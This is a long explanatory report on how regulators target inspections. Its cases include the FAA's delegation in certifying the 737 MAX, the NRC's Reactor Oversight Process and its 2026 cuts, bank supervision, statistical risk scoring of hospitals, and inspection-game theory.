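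The FAA allows qualified Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. It meant to delegate checks of low-risk, well-understood designs and have its own engineers check novel or safety-critical ones. For the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The FAA initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016, and the other in January 2017 after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

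### What the FAA's engineers did not see

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing never told the FAA, and its engineers recorded four seconds as a typical reaction time. How severe the failure would be, and so how much backup the system needed, depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, which spared it more complex assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

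Boeing also had an analysis that rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the company treated the analysis as an internal document, so the FAA neither received it nor had to review it. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who held delegated FAA authority asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Nobody passed the question to the FAA, because no rule required it.

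Boeing's senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

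Some of this was deliberate. Minutes from 2013 show Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing replies that its employees repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version in flight tests.

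Both accounts can be true, because the information reached the FAA in pieces and nobody put the pieces together. The FAA's Boeing office had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. But extra staff would have helped only if one of them had been assigned to follow MCAS across all the offices involved.

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA's draft review found gaps in the information Boeing provided but no breach of the rules. An inspector who checked only for compliance would therefore have passed the aircraft.

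### What Congress and the FAA changed

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It told the FAA to require airliner manufacturers to disclose:

- any system that can affect the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew
- how the autopilot and automatic throttle work and fail
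- any failure or condition that the firm expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of these flight control systems, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS fits nearly every item. Manufacturers must give this information to the FAA itself, even where company staff approve designs on its behalf. In January 2024, the FAA proposed a rule to implement this requirement. Firms would also have to report any discovery or design change that materially alters an earlier disclosure. At set milestones, the FAA would reassess whether changes had made a system novel or unusual. Under these rules, the March 2016 redesign should have triggered a report and a fresh assessment, although the firm still judges first what is "material".

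Congress later extended several parts of the Act and added yearly training for company staff who act for the regulator, according to FAA testimony.

Progress has been slower on the Changed Product Rule, which determines how far a modified aircraft must meet current standards instead of older ones. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) still recommended definitions for the rule's main terms. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists its own recommendation to update the rule as open.

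In June 2026 the FAA also proposed new standards for large aircraft that would reduce the need for exemptions and for special conditions, the one-off rules it uses when a design feature is too novel for its ordinary standards. This is sensible where a feature has become common and engineers understand it, and it could free their time for features that are new.

### Which changes should bring an inspector

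The NRC's rule for changes at nuclear plants, known as 50.59, shows how a regulator can limit what it has to approve. A plant may change its equipment or procedures without NRC approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. For example, a change needs approval if it would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers, or if it could create a different type of accident. For changes made without approval, the plant keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

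A regulator could assess a change by asking how it affects what the system can do and how people could stop it. Physical size is a poor guide to which changes matter. The MCAS redesign, for example, altered software that pilots did not know about.

| Question | MCAS in March 2016 |
|---|---|
| Can the system now do more? | Yes, the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |
| Can it act in new conditions? | Yes, at lower speeds |
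| Can one fault set it off? | Yes, a single bad sensor |
| Do people have little time to stop it? | Yes, a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic |
| Does the change undermine an earlier approval? | Yes, the FAA had approved plans based on the weaker version |

One "yes" might justify a call to the firm's engineers. Several should bring an inspection before the change goes into service.

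Small changes can also add up. Suppose a firm must seek approval for any change that raises risk by more than 15%, and it makes ten changes that each raise it by 10%. None of them needs approval, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. A regulator can avoid this by comparing the product with the last version it examined fully instead of the version just before the change. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee similarly recommends that the FAA consider all relevant earlier design changes when it decides whether a new one is significant.

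Reviewing every change would overwhelm most regulators. If a firm makes 500 changes a year and each takes four hours to review, reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours, as much as a nuclear site's whole baseline inspection early in 2026. Reviewing a random 50 of the changes that the firm called minor would take 200 hours. If the firm had wrongly classified ten of the 500 as minor, the sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If the regulator found one, it could then examine the rest.

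Requiring advance approval also delays improvements, including safety fixes. It makes most sense where a change could do great harm before anyone can reverse it. If the firm can quickly undo a change, a prompt report may be enough.

### Resident inspectors and dedicated teams

Officials can judge whether a change matters only if they know the firm well. The NRC has two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, who walk through the plant, watch the control room and attend meetings every day. The NRC's usual figure is 1,481 hours of direct work per employee a year, so two inspectors supply nearly 3,000 hours.

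The Federal Reserve makes one staff member responsible for each bank in its regional programme and gives each bank in its large-bank programme a dedicated team. In 2014 it assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At the NRC's annual hours per staff member, that would be about 22,000 to 30,000 hours a year for each company. The teams adjust their plans for later examinations based on what they learn during the year.

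Inspectors in continuous contact with a firm learn what is normal there. A resident inspector who has passed the same pump for two years may notice a new noise that a visitor would miss. A bank supervisor can compare what a manager says in September with what the same manager said in March. Working on the premises matters most where evidence is physical. It matters less in banking, and British supervisors generally do not station staff permanently at banks.

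Silicon Valley Bank shows what a dedicated team can find and the risk of starting late. The Federal Reserve began to form a team only after the bank had passed $100 billion in assets, and planned for it to take over in July 2021. That November, supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed its ability to meet withdrawals. In May 2022 they criticised its board, internal audit and risk management. The finding on its interest rate modelling that was still open when the bank failed came in November 2022, less than four months before the failure. Of the 31 findings open at the failure, 24 dated from August 2021 or later. The new team does not explain the whole increase in findings, because the bank was also changing and its supervisors were applying stricter standards.

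Inspectors who know a plant well can still miss a new kind of failure. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The damage took years, and the plant had resident inspectors throughout. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002.

### Capture and what might prevent it

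Regulatory capture can occur when officials who work closely with one firm come to see problems as its managers do, or hope to work there later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing. In one dispute, senior FAA managers overruled at least 18 of the agency's officials, most of them technical experts, who thought that fragments from a failed engine could damage the 737 MAX's rudder cable and that the design did not meet the rules.

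Managers may have good reasons to overrule experts, so that decision does not prove capture. But if it was capture, it happened above the specialists, and moving inspectors between firms would not have prevented it. A written explanation that someone outside that chain of command could review would have been a better safeguard.

Regulators can rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too close to the firms they inspect. The NRC has limited resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank supervisor, has moved the heads of its large-bank teams after about five years. But rotation also wastes inspectors' knowledge of a particular firm. If a new inspector needs a year to learn a plant, learning takes up 14% of a seven-year posting but 33% of a three-year one. If a plant has two resident inspectors, the regulator can replace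 them at different times so that they are never both new.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when a team member had audited the factory before. This supports rotating inspectors, though factories may also have improved between visits, and private auditors face different pressures from public inspectors.

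Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable, which allowed *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) to compare how each treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state supervisors partly offset this with more upgrades. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones also had more bank failures. Alternating agencies can therefore expose leniency that a single agency might not notice. The paper found no evidence that supervisors' hopes of a job in banking explained the difference, and attributed it mainly to how much weight they gave the local economy. Rules that make officials wait before joining a bank may still be worthwhile, but they would not have addressed that cause.

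Cross-firm reviews give dedicated teams another way to compare the firm they supervise with others. Each year the Federal Reserve examines capital, liquidity and cybersecurity at several large banks, using the same scope at each bank, so a team may find that a practice it had accepted is unusual. There is little direct evidence on how much these reviews reduce capture.

A second layer of officials can also miss problems. Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. A regulator could test its teams more directly by picking a few firms at random and having a team from elsewhere grade each one without seeing the existing grade. If the outsiders' grades were consistently lower, the regulator should first check whether the resident team knew something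 the outsiders did not, and then look for capture.

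## Using accident and violation records

Serious accidents are usually too rare for one firm's record to be a good guide to how much inspection it needs, even though that record seems the most direct evidence. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of a period without one is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of accidents in that period. An airline with 0.2 expected accidents a year therefore has an 82% chance of a year without one, and an airline twice as dangerous has a 67% chance.

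Suppose a regulator thinks an airline is equally likely to be the safer kind or the more dangerous kind. The regulator should raise the chance that it is the safer kind to 55% after one clean year and 88% after ten. A year with a single accident is slightly stronger evidence than a clean year, and raises the chance that the airline is the more dangerous kind from 50% to 62%.

Regulators who send inspectors wherever accidents have just happened can also overestimate how much the inspections help. Among 1,000 equally safe firms, each with 0.2 expected accidents a year, about 181 will have at least one accident this year, averaging 1.1 each. Next year those 181 firms will average 0.2, like the rest, so their accidents will fall by 82% even if no inspector visits. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because the firms were selected after an unlucky year.

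### Pulling a short record towards the average

Real firms do differ, so a bad record is usually part luck and part danger. A regulator can allow for both by blending the firm's record with the industry average:

estimated accidents a year = (a + accidents) / (b + years)

The ratio a/b is the industry average, and b is the number of years of data a firm needs before its own record counts as much as that average. The right b depends on how much firms' underlying rates differ. If every airline had the same rate, the variance of their yearly accident counts would equal the mean, here 0.2. If the variance is 0.21, the extra 0.01 is the variance of the airlines' underlying rates, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. Then a is (0.2/0.1)², or 4, and b is 4/0.2, or 20 years.

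| Airline's record | Raw accidents a year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None in 1 year | 0 | 0.19 |
| One in 1 year | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Two in 5 years | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| None in 10 years | 0 | 0.13 |
| Six in 10 years | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The airline with an accident in its only year has a raw accident rate five times the average, but the regulator should treat it as about 19% more dangerous than average. The airline with six accidents in ten years should concern the regulator more, even though its raw rate is lower.

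A regulator needs a lot of data to tell a variance of 0.21 from one of 0.20. It would need records from roughly 3,000 airlines with one year of data each, but only about 30 with ten years each, because real differences between airlines persist from year to year and luck does not. OSHA's lists improved for a similar reason when researchers ranked workplaces on four years of injuries rather than one.

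The regulator should also compare a new airline's record with the average for other new airlines, and measure rates per flight instead of per year where firms differ in size. It should give old years less weight if the firm has changed a lot since then. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to do this and kept a good rating from before the bank tripled in size.

### Counting lesser events instead

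Precursors and violations are much more common than accidents, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. If airlines average ten incidents a year and differ from each other as much as in the example above, b falls from 20 years to 0.4. One year of an airline's own incidents then gets 71% of the weight in the estimate, compared with 5% for one year of accidents. But a good estimate of an airline's incident rate is useful only if airlines with more incidents also tend to have more accidents.

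The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts events that its analysts judge to have brought a plant measurably closer to damaging its reactor core. These events, called precursors, can include the failure of a backup pump or a storm that cuts off the plant's outside power. Counting precursors is better than counting every fault equally, though it relies on the analysts' model of how accidents happen.

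Violation counts depend on what inspectors record as well as how often they visit. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, separates problems that inspectors found from problems that came to light on their own, for example when equipment failed. Over about 20 years, the number that came to light on their own fell by between 25% and 50%. The number that inspectors found fell far more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again by 2024. This swing coincided with changes in inspection rather than sudden changes in plant safety. In 2015 the NRC had trained inspectors to apply the threshold for recording a problem more consistently, after its regional offices had come to apply it differently, and in 2020 the pandemic disrupted inspections.

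Reports from firms have a different weakness, because firms will report less if regulators punish them for what they report. Suppose one airline has 100 incidents a year and reports 90 of them, while another has 150 and reports 60. A regulator that ranks them by number of reports will send its inspectors to the safer and more honest airline, and the other will learn that it can avoid inspections by underreporting.

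One remedy is to go easier on problems that a firm finds itself. Under the NRC's rules, a plant that finds a moderately serious fault itself can avoid the extra inspection that would follow if inspectors had found it. The plant must still analyse the cause, and inspectors review the analysis. The fault is just as dangerous either way, but a plant that finds its own faults has shown that its checks work. Regulators can also compare firms' reports with records that firms keep for other reasons, such as maintenance logs and insurance claims.

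### Whether risk scores predicted bad hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, has tried to predict poor care from data on a scale that few safety regulators could match. Its first tool combined hundreds of weighted indicators with comments that staff coded by hand, and critics attacked its complexity and its poor, out-of-date information, according to *Wisdom of patients*. In 2013 the CQC replaced it with a simpler tool, Intelligent Monitoring, which used about 150 indicators for each hospital trust (a body that runs one or more public hospitals). The indicators included death rates, waiting times, whistleblowers' reports and the share of staff who had a flu vaccination.

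The CQC scored each indicator 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. It added up the scores, weighted equally, and divided by the highest possible total. Trusts at 7% or more went into band 1, the riskiest, and those below 2.5% went into band 6.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors later gave in 103 inspections of 90 trusts. On average, the inspections began 77 days after the CQC published the scores. The CQC had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score, so the researchers could also see what inspectors found at supposedly safe trusts.

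| Rating after inspection | Higher-risk trusts | Lower-risk trusts |
|---|---|---|
| "Requires improvement" or "inadequate" | 39 of 50 in bands 1–3 (78%) | 43 of 53 in bands 4–6 (81%) |
| "Inadequate" | 6 of 27 in band 1 (22%) | 7 of 76 in bands 2–6 (9%) |

The scores were useless for finding trusts in the two lower ratings. They classified 49 of the 103 inspections correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. They did a little better at finding the very worst trusts. Band 1's 27 inspections included six of the 13 "inadequate" ratings, compared with the three or four expected from a random 27. But chance could plausibly explain that gap, and the CQC would have missed more than half of the worst trusts by relying on band 1.

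Griffiths and colleagues reported that the tool was 73% accurate on this harder task, but predicting "not inadequate" every time would have been 87% accurate. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when bad firms are rare, so regulators assessing a risk score should ask what share of the bad firms it identifies and how many good firms they would have to inspect to find them.

The researchers could not tell why the scores failed. Giving every indicator equal weight may have diluted the useful ones, or trust-wide figures may have obscured one bad ward. The CQC may also have used other intelligence to decide which trusts to visit early, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

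The inspectors' ratings could be wrong too. An interviewee in *Accounting for failure*, a study of risk-based regulation in English hospitals, described hospitals making special efforts to impress inspectors and "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". If ratings are unreliable, even a perfect measure of care would predict them badly. But without other evidence, the CQC would have had no reason to trust the risk scores over its own inspectors.

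Targeting inspections also offered little benefit because 82 of the 103 inspections ended in one of the two lower ratings. Griffiths and colleagues suggested inspecting every trust in turn, or choosing at random, unless someone could build a better tool. King's College London, where they did the research, says their work led the CQC to redesign its system.

Some statistical monitoring has found real problems. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College London has sent English hospitals monthly alerts about deaths, covering 122 diagnoses and procedures. One of its early alerts helped prompt an investigation that found severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*.

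The system keeps a running total of the evidence that deaths are too high. A simplified version that looks for a doubled death rate adds d × ln 2 − m each month, where d is the number of deaths and m is the number expected. The total can't fall below zero. If a hospital expects five deaths a month, a month with five deaths subtracts 1.5 and a month with ten adds 1.9. If the alarm is set at 5, three months in a row with ten deaths each would trigger it. A lower setting would catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms.

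This method is used to detect a change in one common outcome, while the CQC's tool was meant to summarise a whole organisation in a single number. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2011) likewise treats rating organisations, choosing which to inspect and watching for new problems as separate tasks that need different tools.

### Inspecting repeat offenders more, to deter them

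A bad record can justify more inspection even if it doesn't predict future accidents or violations, because firms will try harder to avoid a bad record if it brings more inspection. The economist Winston Harrington showed how this works in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), where he sought to explain why American plants mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were small.

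In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a good group, which it inspects rarely and fines little or nothing, and a bad group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the bad group. If a firm in the bad group passes an inspection, it has some chance of returning to the good group.

For example, suppose 100 firms would each have to spend $10,000 a year to comply. The largest legal fine is $15,000, and the regulator can carry out 30 inspections a year. If it spreads them evenly, a firm that breaks the rules expects to pay $4,500 a year in fines, so none comply.

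Now suppose the regulator inspects 10% of the good group each year, with no fine for a first offence, and 50% of the bad group, with the full fine. A firm in the bad group that passes an inspection has a one-in-five chance of returning to the good group. A firm that never complies ends up in the bad group permanently and pays an average of $7,500 a year, while one that always complies pays $10,000. The cheapest plan is to break the rules while in the good group and comply while in the bad one. A firm that does this spends about ten years at a time in each group and pays an average of $5,000 a year.

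About half the firms are therefore complying at any time, and the regulator still makes only 30 inspections. Firms in the bad group spend $10,000 a year to avoid an expected fine of $7,500, because they can leave the group only by passing inspections.

Of those 30 inspections, 25 are at firms in the bad group, where inspectors find no violations because the firms are complying. The violators are all in the good group, which gets the other five inspections. A regulator that judged inspections by the number of violations found would move its inspectors away from the bad group, and the firms there would lose their reason to comply.

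The model assumes that firms understand the rules and that inspectors recognise violations. It also works better for violations than for accidents, because a firm can choose to follow the rules, whereas moving it to the bad group after a single accident would partly punish it for bad luck.

The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on plants that repeatedly violate air pollution rules and can label them "high priority violators", which most plants find costly even apart from the fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses data on plants and enforcement to estimate what fines, the label and investment in cleaner equipment cost plants. It then simulates what would happen if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. In the simulation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its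 current level, the agency would have to raise fines by 519%.

An example shows why the gains can be so large. Suppose a plant is fined for a fault that would cost $10,000 to repair. With a flat fine of $6,000 a year, leaving the fault alone for two years costs $12,000, while repairing it after the first fine costs $16,000, so the plant leaves it alone. If the fine is instead $1,000 in the first year and $11,000 in the second, leaving the fault alone still costs $12,000, but repairing it after the first fine costs only $11,000, so the plant repairs it and pays $1,000 in fines instead of $12,000.

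That example does not involve inspection hours. In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues likewise illustrate the value of escalation with a case in which inspectors visit every time and catch every violation. Their results are good evidence for treating repeat offenders more harshly overall, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from extra inspections rather than fines. The results also come from simulations, so their accuracy depends on the model of how plants respond.

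### How the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process works

In April 2000, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which uses set thresholds to decide when a plant gets more than the baseline level of inspection. Many people had found the NRC's earlier ratings inconsistent, subjective and opaque.

It covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Three concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping accident-response systems working, and maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material. The other four are emergency preparedness, workers' radiation exposure, the public's radiation exposure, and security.

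The NRC gets its information from performance indicators that plants report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and from its own inspections. Inspectors check samples of the reported figures against operating logs and maintenance records, but they concentrate on what the indicators can't measure, such as whether the plant's design is sound. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes these inspections as "indicative and not diagnostic", meaning that inspectors look for signs of trouble and leave the causes to later inspections. Inspectors may use a plant's own assessments to decide where to look, but not to justify inspecting less.

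When NRC inspectors find a problem, they ask whether the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If both are true and the problem is more than minor, it becomes a finding. The NRC grades each finding green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of risk, and also assigns colours to performance indicators.

The colours feed into a table called the Action Matrix, which sets the response. The version the NRC issued in May 2026 begins as follows.

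| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings the plant identified itself | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | Other white results | Adds an inspection of how the plant analysed and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One yellow result | Adds a broader inspection and checks for itself how far the problem extends |

Column 4 is for plants with more serious problems, and column 5 is for unacceptable performance. More senior officials become involved as a plant moves across the table. The table lets the public see in advance what will lead to more inspection, and a plant's managers can't easily persuade the NRC not to increase it.

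The matrix can respond only to what inspectors and indicators detect. In April 2002, the month after workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor, NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant to present their assessment of the plant for the previous year. They had rated it one of the best in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group that often criticises the NRC. In two of the NRC's regions, the group counted an average of 46 out of 58 reactors in column 1 between 2000 and 2010, which meant that most plants there received only the baseline inspections.

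### What has changed since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear plant construction, required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections. On 23 May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise the oversight process to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. In February 2026, after the 2025 switch to minimum samples, NRC staff proposed the largest change to the process since it began. The hours below are yearly averages for a typical site with two reactors.

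| Baseline inspection | Before | Staff proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) shows that the commissioners approved the plan with some changes on 25 March 2026. Moving the engineering inspection to every three years cuts its average by 79%, from 280 hours a year to about 58. The staff's total had assumed a yearly inspection, so this change alone would lower that total to about 1,130 hours. The commissioners also kept a team inspection of how plants fix their problems, which the staff had wanted to drop, so the present total is probably between 1,130 and 1,250 hours. The new baseline took effect on 1 July.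 The NRC approved the security cuts separately on 3 April, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding, from 18 May. A problem must now generally have had an actual effect on the plant. A fault that makes an unplanned shutdown more likely, but neither disables nor endangers a supporting system, now counts as minor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Plants must still correct minor problems, but inspectors do not record them as findings. NRC staff argued that the old test was too subjective and that the new one would let inspectors concentrate on more serious matters.

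The case for fewer inspection hours rests mainly on the plants' safety record. Accident precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, unplanned shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the oversight process's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of white, yellow and red findings has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as putting the oversight savings at around $9 million and 40 full-time posts.

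Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to an earlier proposal to cut inspections, arguing that inspections had contributed to good performance, according to Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs*. How much this matters depends on why the plants improved. The NRC staff credit changes to equipment, fewer parts whose failure alone could cause trouble, and better maintenance. If inspectors visit less, the new equipment will still be there, at least until it ages, but maintenance could slip.

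The staff also looked at how many findings each procedure produced per hour. Inspections of how plants fix their problems produced 972 findings in ten years, the most of any procedure. Only 12 were white, and none of those came from the large team inspections. This is reasonable evidence that the team inspections were an inefficient way to find serious faults, but weaker evidence that they did no good, because plants may have fixed problems before the teams arrived, like the firms in Harrington's bad group. The staff acknowledged that inspections have value even when they find nothing.

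They also warned that inspectors may miss some hidden faults without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, and that fewer inspection hours could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. The official who signed for one of the NRC's four regional offices refused to concur with the paper. The staff considered a formal objection to the new threshold for findings, but the NRC has not published that objection.

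The higher threshold will also make it harder to tell whether the cuts were a mistake. Green findings will fall from 2026 whether or not plants get safer, so the NRC can't compare the new counts with the old ones. White and more serious findings may also fall because inspectors are doing less inspection, which would keep plants in column 1 and prevent the extra inspections the matrix is supposed to trigger.

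The NRC plans to review the changes by December 2028. Precursors and unplanned shutdowns will be the most useful evidence, since neither depends much on how inspectors record problems. But if the country's plants have ten precursors a year, they will have about 25 between July 2026 and the review. If the true rate rose by a fifth, the expected number would be 30, but even without a rise there would be a chance of about 18% of seeing 30 or more. If the NRC had first cut hours at a randomly chosen half of the sites, it would have had a comparison group, though it would still have needed to track events more common than precursors to see a difference by 2028.

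## Choosing between fixed rules, inspectors' judgement and chance

A regulator can choose its next inspection by following a timetable, relying on an inspector's judgement or selecting a firm at random. The method affects which faults inspectors find and how firms behave between inspections.

Deterrence is the effect that a possible penalty has on firms before any inspector arrives. A firm that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In Chile, for example, the fine for selling hake, an overfished species, during the annual September ban was $200 in 2015. If a seller could earn $20 a day from hake, selling it would be profitable whenever the chance of a visit that day was below 10%, ignoring the value of any fish that inspectors confiscate.

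Sellers respond to the chance of inspection they perceive, which may differ from the real one. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) model sellers who combine their initial estimate with what they see, much as a regulator can combine a firm's accident record with the industry average. Suppose a seller expects visits on 5% of days and gives that estimate the same weight as 20 days' experience. After three visits in the next ten days, the estimate rises to (1 + 3)/(20 + 10), or 13%, and the seller stops selling hake. A neighbour who hears about the visits may stop too, even without being inspected.

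### A small inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they worked on checking compliance with arms control agreements. In the example below, breaking a rule saves a firm $10,000 a quarter and does $50,000 of harm. An inspection costs the regulator $4,000 and always catches a violation. Catching one limits the harm to $10,000 and brings a $40,000 fine. The regulator counts harm and inspection costs but not the fine, because the fine only transfers money.

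| | Firm complies | Firm breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Firm: $0. Regulator: −$4,000 | Firm: −$30,000. Regulator: −$14,000 |
| Regulator stays away | Firm: $0. Regulator: $0 | Firm: +$10,000. Regulator: −$50,000 |

No predictable choice works for long. If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies, and the regulator would then rather save the $4,000 cost of inspecting. If it never inspects, the firm breaks the rule, and the regulator would then rather inspect.

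The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The firm gains nothing on average from breaking the rule when the chance of an inspection, p, is 25% (10,000 − 40,000p = 0). The regulator does equally well by inspecting or staying away when the firm breaks the rule 10% of the time, and either choice then loses it $5,000 a quarter on average.

The regulator can do much better by announcing the probability of inspection, but not the date, and sticking to it. If it promises a 26% chance of inspection each quarter, breaking the rule costs the firm $400 on average, so the firm complies. The regulator's only loss is then the cost of inspecting, which averages $1,040 a quarter, compared with $4,000 if it inspected every time. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this inspector leadership in *Inspection games* (2002).

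The promise is harder to keep than to make, because once the firm complies, inspections find no violations and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip some. If firms notice that the actual inspection rate is 15%, they will start breaking the rule again. A regulator can guard against this by having someone outside the inspection team make the draw, and by publishing afterwards how many of the drawn visits took place.

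To deter a violation, the chance of inspection must be at least the firm's gain from violating divided by the fine. If the gain is $10,000, a $15,000 fine requires a 67% chance of inspection. With an $8,000 fine, violating would be profitable even if inspection were certain.

Firms can also count visits. Suppose everyone knows that the regulator makes exactly one visit a year, and the firm can break the rule in one quarter of its choice. Once the visit is over, the firm can break the rule without being caught until January. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves games of this kind. With the payoffs in the table, the regulator does best if the visit has a one-in-seven chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a four-in-seven chance of falling in the last. The firm can still expect to gain about $4,300 from its violation.

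If the regulator makes a fresh random draw each quarter, giving every firm a 26% chance of inspection each time, a firm averages barely more than one visit a year and can't rule out a visit in any quarter. But 30% of firms would go a whole year without a visit, so a regulator that wants to see every firm also needs a baseline inspection.

### What a predictable schedule gives away

Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the US monitors that measure particulate pollution, such as soot and dust, sampled the air only one day in six. At the end of each year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the next year's sampling dates on its website. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) tested whether the air was dirtier on the other five days.

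The ground monitors were switched off, so Zou used NASA satellite data, which estimate the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured squares 10 kilometres across. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties.

Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average reading in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the annual average, and it disappeared when recent air had been clean.

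Two checks make coincidence unlikely. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day. The gap also disappeared around 490 of the one-day-in-six sites when they closed, even though the EPA's calendar continued. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on the others, so polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than postponing them to the next day.

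The EPA penalises whole counties for dirty air, so local governments have a reason to help reduce pollution on monitored days. They were 10% more likely to begin a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on those days than on unmonitored ones. This difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, and the data do not show who arranged the rest of the reduction in pollution.

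A gap of 7% can hide a breach. If ground-level air followed the satellite pattern, a month whose monitored days averaged 14.5 micrograms would have a true average of about 15.3. A county over the limit would appear to the EPA to be within it.

The EPA estimated in 1993 that sampling every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling one day in six. Sites that sampled one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Another remedy would be to keep sampling one day in six but draw the days at random and in secret, though the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one costs more to run.

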